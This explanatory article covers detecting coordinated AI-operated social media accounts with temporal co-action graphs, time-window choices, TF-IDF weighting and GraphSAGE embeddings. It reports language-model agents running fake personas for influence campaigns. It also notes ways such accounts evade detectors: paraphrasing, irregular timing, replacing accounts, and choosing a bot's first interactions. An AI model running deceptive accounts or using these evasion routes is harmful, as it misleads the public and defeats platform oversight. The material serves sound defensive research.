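# Detecting coordinated AI-operated accounts with temporal graph embeddings and community detection

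## What coordinated AI-operated accounts are

Coordinated AI-operated accounts are social media accounts that work towards a shared goal while a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, chooses most of what they post and do. Many belong to influence operations, which are covert, organised campaigns to shift opinion through accounts that hide who runs them. Social media companies were removing such campaigns well before language models could write passable posts. Older campaigns could often be detected by their copied text and regular posting times. A language model can vary both, so the record of which accounts interact with each other, and when, becomes more important evidence. A program can use that record to build a graph that changes over time, compute a numerical description of each account, and sort the accounts into groups. A group found this way may be a campaign or a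 fan club, so detection also requires deciding which signs distinguish the two.

### Coordination, inauthenticity and automation

A detector might look for coordination, inauthenticity or automation. Accounts are coordinated if they act together towards a shared goal, openly or covertly. An account is inauthentic if it misleads people about who runs it, and automated if software rather than a person decides or carries out what it does. AI-operated accounts are automated accounts for which a language model makes most of the decisions.

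Coordination, inauthenticity and automation can each occur alone. Tenants who agree at a meeting to write on their council's page that evening, by hand and under their own names, are only coordinated. If a retired engineer poses online as a young nurse, acting alone and writing each post by hand, the account is only inauthentic. A weather service that uses a script to post storm warnings from an account labelled as a bot is only automating.

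Real cases mix coordination, deception and automation, but platform policies do not always cover all three. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the offence for which Meta removes influence networks, as coordinated networks that mislead people using false identities. This definition does not require automation, so a removal under the policy is evidence of coordination and deception, but establishing the role of AI requires other evidence.

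In 2026, Meta removed an Iranian network of 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram ones. The operators posed as American students, activists and graphic designers, and made some of their memes with AI. The published details fit people who ran the accounts themselves and used AI only to make images. If so, the accounts were coordinated and inauthentic but not AI-operated, although Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes the network as an "AI operation".

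Honest accounts can also be coordinated and partly automated. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts, and that openly disclosed AI tools could help people with little time or a weak command of the language take part in politics. Supporters of a petition who all used such a tool would deceive nobody, but in a record of who posted what and when, they might look much like a deceptive campaign.

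Some fake accounts leave no such record. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. It believes a script mass-produced them for later scams. The accounts had done almost nothing, so they lacked the behavioural signals that classifiers usually rely on. Meta found them partly through signals at registration and partly through their names, which were strings of Hindi characters that no Hindi speaker would use. A graph of interactions can't reveal accounts like these until somebody uses them. They then enter the graph as new nodes, however long ago they were registered.

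### How a language model changes a bot

A scripted bot follows rules that its operator wrote in advance, such as reposting a particular account or publishing a slogan at noon. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say that classic operations relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Detectors therefore look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. This method can still catch some operations that use AI. In a network that Meta traced to Ukraine and Bulgaria, one cluster of accounts posted identical narratives in very short succession, even though the operators used language models to write articles for the websites behind it.

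The most obvious change is that a model can word one message a thousand different ways, so a search for duplicates finds little. It can also keep a persona's biography, tone and memory of earlier exchanges consistent. Meta reports "full-stack synthetic personas", for which operators generate the profile photo, videos of the same invented person, the biography and research papers. Its example is a Russian network built around a fictitious think tank, the International Burke Institute. Despite the elaborate personas, only about 200 accounts followed the network's Pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

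AI also changes replies, because a model can generate a response to a specific post where a script would paste a stock comment. The operators of an influence-for-hire network in Israel, which had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, connected clusters of fake accounts to a commercial AI service. The service mass-produced comments that fitted the context under posts by the network's main accounts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". The comments may have read like those of unconnected people, but the child accounts kept commenting on posts by the same mother accounts, and rewording the comments does not change that pattern.

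Accounts that adapt to feedback would be harder to detect. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect accounts to try out many variants of a message, measure engagement and spread the most successful one. They also expect posting rhythms irregular enough to escape a test for synchrony. This is largely a projection from what the components can do. If it happens, the interaction pattern will shift during a campaign, and a detector trained on earlier patterns may miss the new ones.

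For now, Meta says that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled operations, and that it identified the networks in its report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. That is encouraging, but the report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it would not include an operation that defeated those methods. Some of the detection also depended on outside help, as the Burke Institute network came to light after a tip from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

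### The documented cases

The first well-studied case is the fox8 botnet, which researchers at Indiana University found on Twitter, now X, in 2023. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Observatory on Social Media, 2023) describes more than a thousand fake accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts, added stolen images, and replied to and reposted one another while promoting dubious cryptocurrency and news sites. The best classifiers of the time could not tell the accounts' text from human text under real-world conditions, but the accounts' coordination patterns exposed them. This result makes graph methods look attractive, although fox8 was an early botnet whose members interacted openly with each other, which a more careful operator could avoid.

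The size of a bot network is weak evidence that AI operates it. In August 2026 X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected of being Chinese. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) reports that only about 200 of them were posting about the electricity demand of American data centres, the subject that made the news. X gave no details about the operators or what the other accounts were doing, and the article does not establish that a language model ran any of them.

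OpenAI had described a related case in June, under the name "Data Center Bandwagon". It had banned a cluster of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and often asked for English posts against data centres. Unlike a platform, which sees the accounts but must guess at the prompts, a model provider can see the prompts and knows that AI wrote the text, but it sees less of the accounts that publish it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026), published in October, described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, which between them used sham journalists, a front think tank and mass commenting.

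The boldest claims come from a New York Times investigation of September 2026. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on it, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms ran thousands of fake accounts using agents, programs in which a language model uses software and completes tasks without constant prompting. The groups built their agents on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. US officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times agents built on such models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages.

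One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 ever worked. According to the investigation, these accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of the Israeli elections. Sellek called the project defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models, denied that the company runs influence campaigns, and said the agents' attempts to boost engagement had not been very successful. Whatever the motive, the accounts were inauthentic and a language model ran them. The firm bought the accounts rather than having agents create them.

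### When a network counts as a swarm

The officials' statement seems to conflict with a paper that appeared a month later. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) write that there is currently no clear evidence of fully autonomous AI swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Schroeder is the first author of both papers on swarms, and the later one uses a stricter definition.

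The January paper, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memory, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. The October paper drops the cross-platform condition and adds "collective agency", meaning that the system itself distributes tasks, shares information and revises tactics with less continuous human direction than a conventional operation needs. It treats all its criteria as matters of degree and sorts AI-enabled operations into ranked levels.

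| Level | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages | Run the accounts and the campaign |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Helps many accounts keep distinct identities and publish aligned content | Direct most of the activity |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Responds to engagement, changes messages or targets, coordinates across accounts | Supervise at a distance |
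| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate objectives and reallocates tasks | Little after the launch |

On this ladder, the two statements are mostly compatible. The officials described the range of tasks agents performed, while the October paper is about who makes the decisions. An operator can delegate every task, including registration and replies, and still choose the targets, set the message and decide when to change course. Such an operation would be a network of synthetic personas, or an adaptive campaign if the agents also responded to engagement, but not a fully autonomous swarm. The phrase "at scale" also leaves room for both statements to be true, because nobody has set a threshold and IntelEye had about a thousand working accounts. Meta's position in August was similar to the paper's. It had not yet seen threat actors deploy agents extensively at scale, though it had seen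 automated systems that needed very little human work for each post.

Part of the disagreement, however, is factual, and no definition will resolve it. The officials' statement, as The Jerusalem Post reports it, does not establish whether the agents changed tactics on their own when a message failed or a person stepped in, but logs of the agents' decisions would. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come first, with people supplying strategy, local knowledge and credibility while models supply volume and translation.

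Detection can use a looser definition than the one for a swarm. An account is AI-operated if a language model chooses most of its posts and actions, whether or not the account adapts and regardless of who sets the goal. The fox8 accounts, the Israeli commenting clusters and IntelEye's working accounts probably meet this definition. The Iranian meme accounts probably do not, and nobody outside X can tell whether the 200,000 X accounts do.

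### Graph terms and measures of success

The Mother-Child arrangement illustrates the vocabulary of graphs. Suppose account A comments on a post by account M at 09:02, and account B comments on the same post at 09:04. Each account is a node. Each comment is an edge, a link from the commenter to M, and the time of the comment is the edge's timestamp. Together, the nodes and edges form a small temporal interaction graph.

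An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a node so that similar accounts get similar lists. A and B would probably get similar embeddings because they do the same thing to the same neighbour at nearly the same time, even though they have never interacted with each other.

A community is a set of nodes with more links among them than a reference model predicts, such as one that rewires the edges at random but keeps each account's number of edges the same. Whether a group of accounts forms a community can therefore depend on what counts as an edge. If each edge represents a comment, a hundred child accounts that comment only on M do not obviously form a community, because every edge runs to M and none connects two child accounts. They become a dense cluster if edges instead link any two accounts that comment on the same post within five minutes.

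To judge a detector, researchers need accounts whose status they know, whether from a platform's removals or from a campaign they simulated themselves. Take ten accounts, three from a campaign (C) and seven organic (O), meaning that they are not part of the campaign. A detector ranks them from most to least suspicious as follows:

C O C O O C O O O O

An analyst who flags the top four accounts catches two of the three campaign accounts. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are in the campaign, is 2/4, or 0.50. Recall, the share of campaign accounts that the analyst flagged, is 2/3, or about 0.67. Flagging the top six would raise recall to 1 and leave precision at 0.50.

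Both figures depend on where in the ranking the analyst stops. AUC (area under the curve) covers the whole ranking. It is the probability that a random campaign account ranks above a random organic one. With three campaign accounts and seven organic ones, there are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The first campaign account ranks above all seven organic accounts, the second above six and the third above four, so the AUC is 17/21, or about 0.81. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

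Average precision also covers the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. It is the mean of the precision at each rank where a campaign account appears, here 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which gives about 0.72. A random ordering of a long list scores close to the share of campaign accounts in it, so an average precision of 0.3 may be poor on one dataset and excellent on another. The difference from AUC matters in practice because campaign accounts are usually far rarer than three in ten, and a detector with a high AUC can then still flag mostly innocent people.

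## Turning an activity log into a temporal graph

A platform's activity log has one line per action. The survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) describes an action by its type (such as a reply or a repost), the account it affects, the content involved and a timestamp. Some of these fields can be empty, since an ordinary post affects no particular account and a follow has no content. Researchers build two quite different kinds of graph from such a log, and the choice between them strongly affects which campaigns they can find.

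### Direct interactions and co-actions

A graph of direct interactions has an edge from each account to every account it replied to, mentioned or reposted. Each edge comes from one line of the log and keeps that line's timestamp, so the log needs little conversion to become a temporal graph.

A co-action graph links two accounts when they do the same thing to the same item, such as reposting the same article. Each link is undirected and comes from two log entries, so it has two timestamps, while a direct edge has one. The analyst has to decide how far apart the two actions can be and still count as acting together.

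As the Mother-Child example showed, accounts that never contact one another have no direct edges, but co-actions can connect them. If an operator tells twenty accounts to repost the same article, the co-action graph has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links among them, and these links grow heavier if the operator repeats the order every day. Twenty ordinary readers who reposted the article would have the same links at first, but most of those links would not grow heavier, because the readers are unlikely to keep choosing the same articles at the same moments.

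*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) compared both approaches on past Twitter campaigns. Linking accounts by who retweeted whom falsely flagged more ordinary users than linking accounts that had posted the same text or retweeted the same post within a set time. Anybody can independently retweet something interesting, and an analyst who follows retweets also needs to know some members of the campaign beforehand. Co-actions even connected the personas that Russia's Internet Research Agency had aimed at opposite audiences, Black Lives Matter activists and Trump supporters. These personas formed one large component, in which a chain of links connects any two accounts.

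Direct edges are still useful when members promote each other, as the fox8 bots did. Co-action links also have a weakness, because others can link their accounts to someone's account without the owner's consent. Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2021) warn in *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* that someone could make an account look coordinated by building a network around it. For example, fifty bots that copied all of the account's reposts might be enough to do this.

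### Building the co-action graph

Many studies follow the steps in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). These studies first build a bipartite graph, with accounts on one side, items on the other, and an edge wherever an account used an item. An item can be a reposted post, a web link, a hashtag, an image, or a half-hour slot in which the account was active. Projection then removes the items and links any two accounts that used the same item.

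The choice of item matters when a language model writes the posts, because rewording removes any link based on identical text. Pacheco and colleagues conjectured that paraphrased posts would still carry the same hashtags, so they linked accounts that used an identical sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. Linking accounts by single hashtags is riskier, because accounts on opposite sides of an argument may use the same ones. Magelinski and colleagues found strong hashtag links between such accounts, so they also tried a stricter rule that counted a hashtag only when it appeared with the same web link or mention.

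The simplest weight for a link is the number of shared actions, but repeated use of one item needs a cap. If one account uses a hashtag twice in a given period and another uses it a hundred times, Magelinski and colleagues give the link a weight of 2. Otherwise, spammers would seem closely tied to every account they overlap with. Popular items cause a different problem, because a post that 1,000 accounts repost creates 499,500 links, nearly all of them meaningless.

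TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a weighting borrowed from text search, reduces the influence of popular items. In the version that Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) use in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, the value of item *j* for account *a* is

x(a, j) = c(a, j) × ln(1 + N / n(j))

where c(a, j) counts how often the account used the item, N is the total number of accounts, and n(j) is how many of them used the item at least once. Among 10,000 accounts, a single repost of something that 5,000 of them reposted gets a value of ln 3, or about 1.1. If only ten reposted it, the value is about 6.9.

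Each account now has a list of such values, and the weight of a link is the cosine similarity of two lists:

similarity(a, b) = (x(a) · x(b)) / (‖x(a)‖ ‖x(b)‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. In the example, sharing the rare item adds about forty times as much to this sum as sharing the popular one. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, which keeps an account from scoring highly just because it is busy. The result is 0 for accounts with no item in common and 1 for accounts that used the same items in the same proportions.

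Most of the remaining links are weak, and analysts usually remove them. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of links by cosine similarity when they studied campaigns about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria's civil war. Mannocci and colleagues observe that researchers typically choose such thresholds without much theoretical justification.

A fixed threshold is also more likely to link busy accounts by chance, despite the denominator. Silva and colleagues estimated how similar two accounts would be by chance, using a reference model that shuffles who used which item but preserves each account's activity and each item's popularity. For two equally active accounts, the typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 at ten uses of a hashtag to above 0.9 at 500. In data on a Cuban campaign, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity near 0.74. Chance would produce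 a value that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

The best version of this method reached a mean AUC of about 0.75 over nine campaigns. But the shuffling ignores the timing of actions and people's interests, so two devoted fans of the same singer could still look suspicious.

Another filter particularly affects new accounts. To have enough evidence for a comparison, Silva and colleagues keep an account only if it has at least ten qualifying posts and has used at least ten different items that ten or more accounts share. In one Chinese campaign, 124 of 699 accounts passed, and in an Iranian one, 227 of 2,519 did. A newly registered account will normally fail, however suspicious its first few actions are, which could benefit an operator who keeps replacing accounts.

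Projection also discards the reason for each link. If ten accounts are all linked to one another, they may have all reposted the same post, or each pair may have shared something different. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires* describes adding the shared URLs back into the finished graph as "reason" nodes to recover this information.

### Six accounts and two posts

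Time can disappear in the projection too. Weber and Falzon (2021), in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, warn that removing it may create invalid associations between accounts. A small example shows how. Accounts A, B and C belong to a campaign, while D, E and F are organic. They repost two posts, P and Q, at these times:

| Account | Reposts P | Reposts Q |
|---|---|---|
| A (campaign) | 09:01 | 13:58 |
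| B (campaign) | 09:04 | 14:01 |
| C (campaign) | 09:08 | – |
| D (organic) | 09:47 | – |
| E (organic) | – | 14:20 |
| F (organic) | – | 14:22 |

If the analyst ignores time, A and B have a cosine similarity of 1. So do C and D, who each reposted only P, 39 minutes apart. Now suppose the analyst links two accounts only if they repost the same post within a time window, and weights the link by the number of such posts.

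| Link | Gap in minutes | Weight, five-minute window | Weight, one-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B–C | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E–F | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 7 | no link | 1 |
| A–E, A–F, B–E, B–F | 19 to 24 | no link | 1 each |
| A–D, B–D, C–D | 39 to 46 | no link | 1 each |

A five-minute window produces three links. A–B and B–C join the campaign accounts into one component, E–F is a coincidence, and D has no links. A one-hour window adds eight links, for a total of eleven. One of the new links, A–C, is a genuine campaign link that the shorter window missed, and the other seven connect campaign accounts to organic ones. All six accounts now form a single component, including C and E, which never reposted the same thing. Ng and Carley (2023), in *Do you hear the people sing?*, chose a five-minute window for their study of French protests partly to avoid such chains, which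 fuse accounts into extremely connected clusters.

Removing links of weight 1 would clean up either graph, but it would leave only A and B and lose C.

The example uses a window that moves with the actions, so any two reposts close enough in time count. Cutting the day into fixed slots is simpler, but it loses links between reposts on either side of a boundary. With five-minute slots starting on the hour, B–C disappears because 09:04 and 09:08 fall into different slots, and A–B drops to a weight of 1 because 14:00 separates their reposts of Q. The remaining links, A–B and E–F, have equal weights, so the campaign now looks the same as the coincidence. Hour-long slots have the same defect, since A's repost at 13:58 is alone in its slot, which removes A–E and A–F and again reduces A–B to 1.

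Two actions *d* minutes apart fall into the same *Z*-minute slot with probability 1 − d/Z. The average probability over all gaps from zero to *Z* is one half, which agrees with Magelinski and colleagues, who state that fixed slots miss half of the links if actions are spread evenly over time. They add that the loss is smaller in practice, though still large.

### What window length does to real campaigns

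The studies that Mannocci and colleagues survey used windows ranging from one second to eleven days. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested how much the choice of window matters. In 14 datasets with labelled campaign accounts, they linked any two accounts that had reposted the same post within 10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours or 1 day. They weighted each link by the number of posts both accounts had reposted within that window. They then merged each window's graph with the next window's, adding up the weights, and divided the result into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for densely linked groups. They used the labels only for scoring.

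Longer windows mostly increased the number of communities rather than their size. In one Chinese dataset, the average number of communities rose from 2.9 with a ten-second window to 576 with a one-day window, while the average community stayed between 0.01% and 0.03% of the accounts. The six-account example overstates how much longer windows merge groups, because a real dataset contains many posts with separate audiences, and a one-hour window is not long enough to merge them all.

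At the shortest windows, communities with a majority of campaign accounts often contained hardly anyone else. As the window grew, precision (here, the share of a community's members with a campaign label) generally fell, because more organic users had time to repost the same content.

Short windows can give high precision and still miss a campaign most of the time. Panayiotou and colleagues calculated precision only over windows in which at least one community had a campaign majority, so windows without such a community do not lower the score. They therefore also report how often such a community appeared. For the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria campaigns, it appeared in more than 80% of windows, even short ones. For the Armenian campaign and one of the two Venezuelan campaigns, it appeared in almost no short windows, so a detector set to ten seconds would have been very precise about these campaigns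 but would rarely have found them.

Timing can also differ between campaigns from the same country. According to *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, the Chinese and Iranian campaigns labelled 2019 showed little or no short-timescale coordination in the web links they shared, but later campaigns from both countries showed such coordination. A time window tuned to an operator's last campaign may therefore not suit its next one.

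Schoch and colleagues favour a one-minute window and found 74% of the accounts in the average campaign, which seems to contradict this. But they counted an account as found if it had even one link over the whole dataset. A campaign can be absent from almost every minute and still leave most of its accounts with a link after several years. For the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, the one-minute rule caught more than 80% of the accounts and falsely flagged about 1% of an equally large group of ordinary users. At that rate, a million ordinary accounts would produce 10,000 false alarms, and perhaps more, since each account in a larger group has more chances of a coincidental match.

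Panayiotou and colleagues also tried windows that overlapped by 50% or 80%, which should recover links lost at the boundaries, but precision and recall barely changed. Even if fixed slots lose up to half of the links, both measures are calculated over accounts, and an account that loses several links usually keeps another. Recall was especially insensitive because it counted every campaign account that landed in any community, even one full of organic users. Merging neighbouring windows may also have helped, as the paper acknowledges. It can place two accounts in one community through partners they share, though it cannot restore a link between them that a boundary has cut. For this pipeline, overlap seems to waste computing time, but a method that relies on exact link weights might still need it.

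The study also measured cohesion, the average weight of the links inside a community, and found that it had little to do with precision. In the Egypt–UAE campaign, the largest community in a one-minute window consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts for most of the campaign, yet its cohesion was low. With one-hour windows, the accounts had time to repost more of the same posts, and cohesion rose in some periods. A community can be precise without being cohesive because cohesion depends on how many posts each pair of members has in common, not just on who the members are. If thirty campaign accounts all repost only one post within a minute, their community is perfectly precise, but every link in it has a weight of 1. Enthusiastic supporters who repost one politician all day can form heavy links, so an analyst who treated heavy links as evidence of a campaign would flag the supporters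 and miss the thirty accounts.

### Weighting by closeness in time

An analyst facing a new campaign has no labels for choosing a time window, but can estimate one from the data. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rule that takes the fastest-spreading 10% of posts and sets the window to the median time they take to reach half of their shares.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, do without a sharp limit. Every co-action counts, but its weight shrinks exponentially with the time between the two actions. The weight of the link between two accounts is

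w = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

The sum runs over the items both accounts used and over the gaps Δt between their actions. If an account used an item repeatedly, each use pairs with the other account's next use of it. The divisor contains n, the number of accounts that used the item, so popular items count for less. The decay rate β controls how fast the weight falls as Δt grows. Timing makes no difference when β = 0, and only near-simultaneous actions matter when β is high.

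Four accounts reposted each post in the six-account example, so n − 1 is 3. With β = 0.1 per minute, A–B gets a weight of 0.49, E–F 0.27, B–C 0.22 and A–C 0.17. The links from A and B to E and F get 0.05 or less, and D's links less than 0.01. This weighting restores the A–C link, which the five-minute window missed, and nearly removes the seven misleading links of the one-hour window. But the coincidental link between E and F still has more weight than the genuine link between B and C. No rule based on closeness in time can correct that after a single shared repost, because the accounts have to act together again, as A and B did.

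The analyst still has to choose β. Iannucci and colleagues try values from 0 to 10 and keep the one that gives the graph the highest modularity, a score for how much denser the links within groups are than chance would predict. They do this separately for reposts, hashtags, mentions and web links, since the timing may differ for each. The procedure needs no labels, so it can be used on a previously unseen campaign. But it selects the time scale that shows the clearest groups, which could be fans rushing to repost a new video.

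On 26 labelled datasets, the method that combined all four action types had the best average rank of the 20 methods tested, 3.12, on a measure that rewards large groups made up mostly of campaign accounts. A five-minute sliding window applied to mentions alone came second with 3.38, so the gain over a well-chosen window was small. The group that best matched a campaign tended to have high precision but low recall, meaning that it included few outsiders but missed most of the campaign's accounts.

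## Embedding accounts that were absent from training

If an operator keeps replacing accounts, a detector will often have to assess accounts created after the embedding model was trained. A transductive model can embed only accounts that were in the training graph. An inductive model can also embed new accounts, because it learns a rule for computing an embedding from an account's features and interactions.

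### Why node2vec and spectral embedding need refitting

The transductive method node2vec, which Aditya Grover and Jure Leskovec introduced in 2016, keeps a table with one row of numbers per account. It takes many short random walks along the graph's edges and adjusts the rows until accounts that often appear close together on the walks have similar ones. A new account has no row in the table, and the model has no rule for computing one because it uses nothing about an account except its row. An older method, DeepWalk, works in much the same way.

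Spectral embedding computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix that records every link in the graph. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every account, and linked accounts tend to get similar numbers. An account's embedding is its list of these numbers. A new account adds a row and a column to the matrix, which can change the eigenvectors and therefore every account's embedding.

An analyst can add new accounts to an existing embedding without recomputing all of it. With node2vec or DeepWalk, the analyst can run a further round of training for the new accounts. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) reports that doing this with DeepWalk was 100 to 500 times slower than the paper's own inductive method at embedding unseen nodes. In a common version of spectral embedding, each account's number equals the average of its neighbours' numbers divided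 by a constant, so the analyst can apply the same formula to a new account and leave the others unchanged. This works for one new account among established ones, but it works badly for fifty new accounts that interact mostly with one another, as a new campaign's might, because most of their neighbours have no numbers to average yet.

The alternative is to refit the whole model, which takes time and can change what each number in an embedding represents. Many of these methods depend only on how similar two embeddings are. Suppose one run gives two accounts the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A second run could rotate both by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), without changing their similarity of 0.8. A classifier trained on the first run to flag accounts with a high first number would then miss both. The analyst can retrain the classifier, or use accounts present in both runs to rotate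 the new embeddings back, but either adds a step to every update.

### How GraphSAGE computes an embedding

Hamilton and colleagues proposed the inductive method GraphSAGE, short for "sample and aggregate". Newer models have overtaken it, but its update is still a good introduction to message passing. ALETHEIA, a system for detecting influence operations, uses GraphSAGE.

To embed an account *v*, GraphSAGE first draws a random sample *S* of its neighbours. The sample has a fixed size, so an account with a million neighbours costs no more to process than one with a hundred. The method then averages the neighbours' features, places the average beside the account's own features, and multiplies the combined list by a matrix of learned weights. In symbols, layer *k* computes

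mₖ(v) = (1/|S|) Σ hₖ₋₁(u), summed over the accounts u in S

hₖ(v) = σ(Wₖ · [hₖ₋₁(v), mₖ(v)])

Here h₀(v) is the account's original list of features, Wₖ holds the weights, and the square brackets join two lists end to end. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. GraphSAGE then divides the result by its Euclidean length, so every embedding has length 1.

A new account might have two features, the share of its posts that are reposts and the share that contain a link. All of its posts are reposts and half contain links, so its features are (1.0, 0.5). It has interacted with accounts R, whose features are (0.9, 0.2), and T, whose features are (0.5, 0.4). The average of R's and T's features is (0.7, 0.3), and appending it to the new account's features gives (1.0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3).

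Suppose that the weight matrix has the rows (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). Real weights would come from training, but these are easy to interpret. The first row measures how much more the account reposts than its neighbours do, and the second averages its link sharing with theirs:

1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4

Both results are positive, so σ leaves them unchanged. Dividing the vector (0.3, 0.4) by its length, 0.5, gives the embedding (0.6, 0.8).

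A second layer repeats the procedure with new weights, using the first layer's embeddings in place of the features. Since R's embedding contains information about R's neighbours, the new account's embedding then includes information from two steps away. Hamilton and colleagues sampled 25 neighbours at one layer and 10 at the other. The second layer improved accuracy by about 10–15% on average. Further layers added at most 5% and made the computation 10 to 100 times slower.

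Training adjusts the weights so that nodes close together on random walks get similar embeddings and random pairs get different ones. If labels are available, training can instead adjust the weights to predict them. Either way, the number of weights depends on the number of features, not the number of accounts, so the same weights can embed an account that registers after training.

Hamilton and colleagues tested GraphSAGE on a graph of 232,965 Reddit posts that linked two posts if the same user had commented on both. They trained on posts from the first 20 days of September 2014 and predicted which forum each later post belonged to. GraphSAGE with simple averaging reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.95 when trained on labels and 0.90 without them. A classifier that used only the posts' features, mostly text, scored 0.59, and adding DeepWalk embeddings to those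 features raised this to 0.69.

However, the posts had an average of 492 links each. The result shows that learned weights can carry over to new nodes with many neighbours, but a newly registered account provides far less evidence.

### Accounts with little or no history

GraphSAGE computes a new account's embedding from the account's features, its interactions and the features of the accounts around it, not from its identity. The new account's features must be measured in the same way as in training. If some of these inputs are missing, the model still returns an embedding. The table shows what the same weights produce when the new account in the example has fewer interactions.

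| Interactions | Neighbour average | Before scaling | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| With R and T | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| With R only | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.35) | (0.27, 0.96) |
| With T only | (0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.45) | (0.74, 0.67) |
| None | (0, 0) | (1.0, 0.25) | (0.97, 0.24) |

When an account has only one interaction, its embedding depends heavily on which account it interacted with. Drawing a larger sample does not help, because Hamilton and colleagues sample with replacement when an account has too few neighbours. If there is only one neighbour, 25 draws return 25 copies of it, and their average is that neighbour's own features. An operator who chooses the first account a bot replies to therefore has considerable control over the bot's first embedding.

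An account without interactions has no neighbours to average, so software commonly sets the average to zero. The first weight, which was meant to compare the account with its neighbours, then gives only the account's own repost share. The model therefore treats having no neighbours the same as having neighbours that never repost or share links. Two accounts without interactions also get equal embeddings if their features are equal, whether or not the same person registered them.

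Nothing in the embedding shows that it is based on only one interaction or none. An analyst could add the number of interactions as a feature, or wait until an account has a minimum number before judging it. Waiting is safer for innocent newcomers but, like the activity filters used with co-action graphs, it favours an operator who keeps replacing accounts. The update also ignores the time of each interaction, which time-aware models use.

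### Role and location in the graph

More interactions do not solve every problem. Imagine that ten accounts from a campaign reply only to the campaign's main account, M, while ten fans reply only to a singer, and the two groups have no contact. Suppose each account's only feature is the number of accounts it has exchanged replies with, which is 10 for M and the singer and 1 for every other account.

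For every commenter, whether a campaign account or a fan, GraphSAGE combines 1 with a neighbour average of 10. For both M and the singer, it combines 10 with a neighbour average of 1. So all twenty commenters share one embedding, and M and the singer share another. Further layers can't separate accounts whose inputs still match. Clustering these embeddings therefore groups M with the singer and the campaign's commenters with the fans.

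The embeddings describe each account's role, such as being at the centre of a group, but not its location (which group it belongs to). Srinivasan and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations*, illustrate the difference with two separate food webs of identical shape, one from a boreal forest and one from the Antarctic. The lynx and the orca are top predators in corresponding places, so they must have the same structural representation, which describes roles. A positional embedding can instead put the lynx near the coyote, which lives in the same forest, and far from the orca.

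Srinivasan and Ribeiro prove that even the most informative structural representation of single nodes gives two nodes the same value exactly when they are isomorphic. Two nodes are isomorphic if one can take the other's place, with other nodes rearranged if necessary, without changing the graph or its features. No choice of weights or number of layers lets a structural representation distinguish such nodes.

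In their experiments, the limit mattered for some tasks and not for others. On PubMed, a graph of medical papers and their citations, a message-passing model called GIN classified papers with an F1 of 0.88, but scored 0.51 at telling real links from false ones, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. A positional method based on matrix factorisation scored 0.86 on the papers and 0.87 on the links. Detecting a campaign may involve both kinds of task. An account's role in the graph can be enough to recognise that it behaves like a mass commenter, but assigning it to the right campaign requires its location in the graph.

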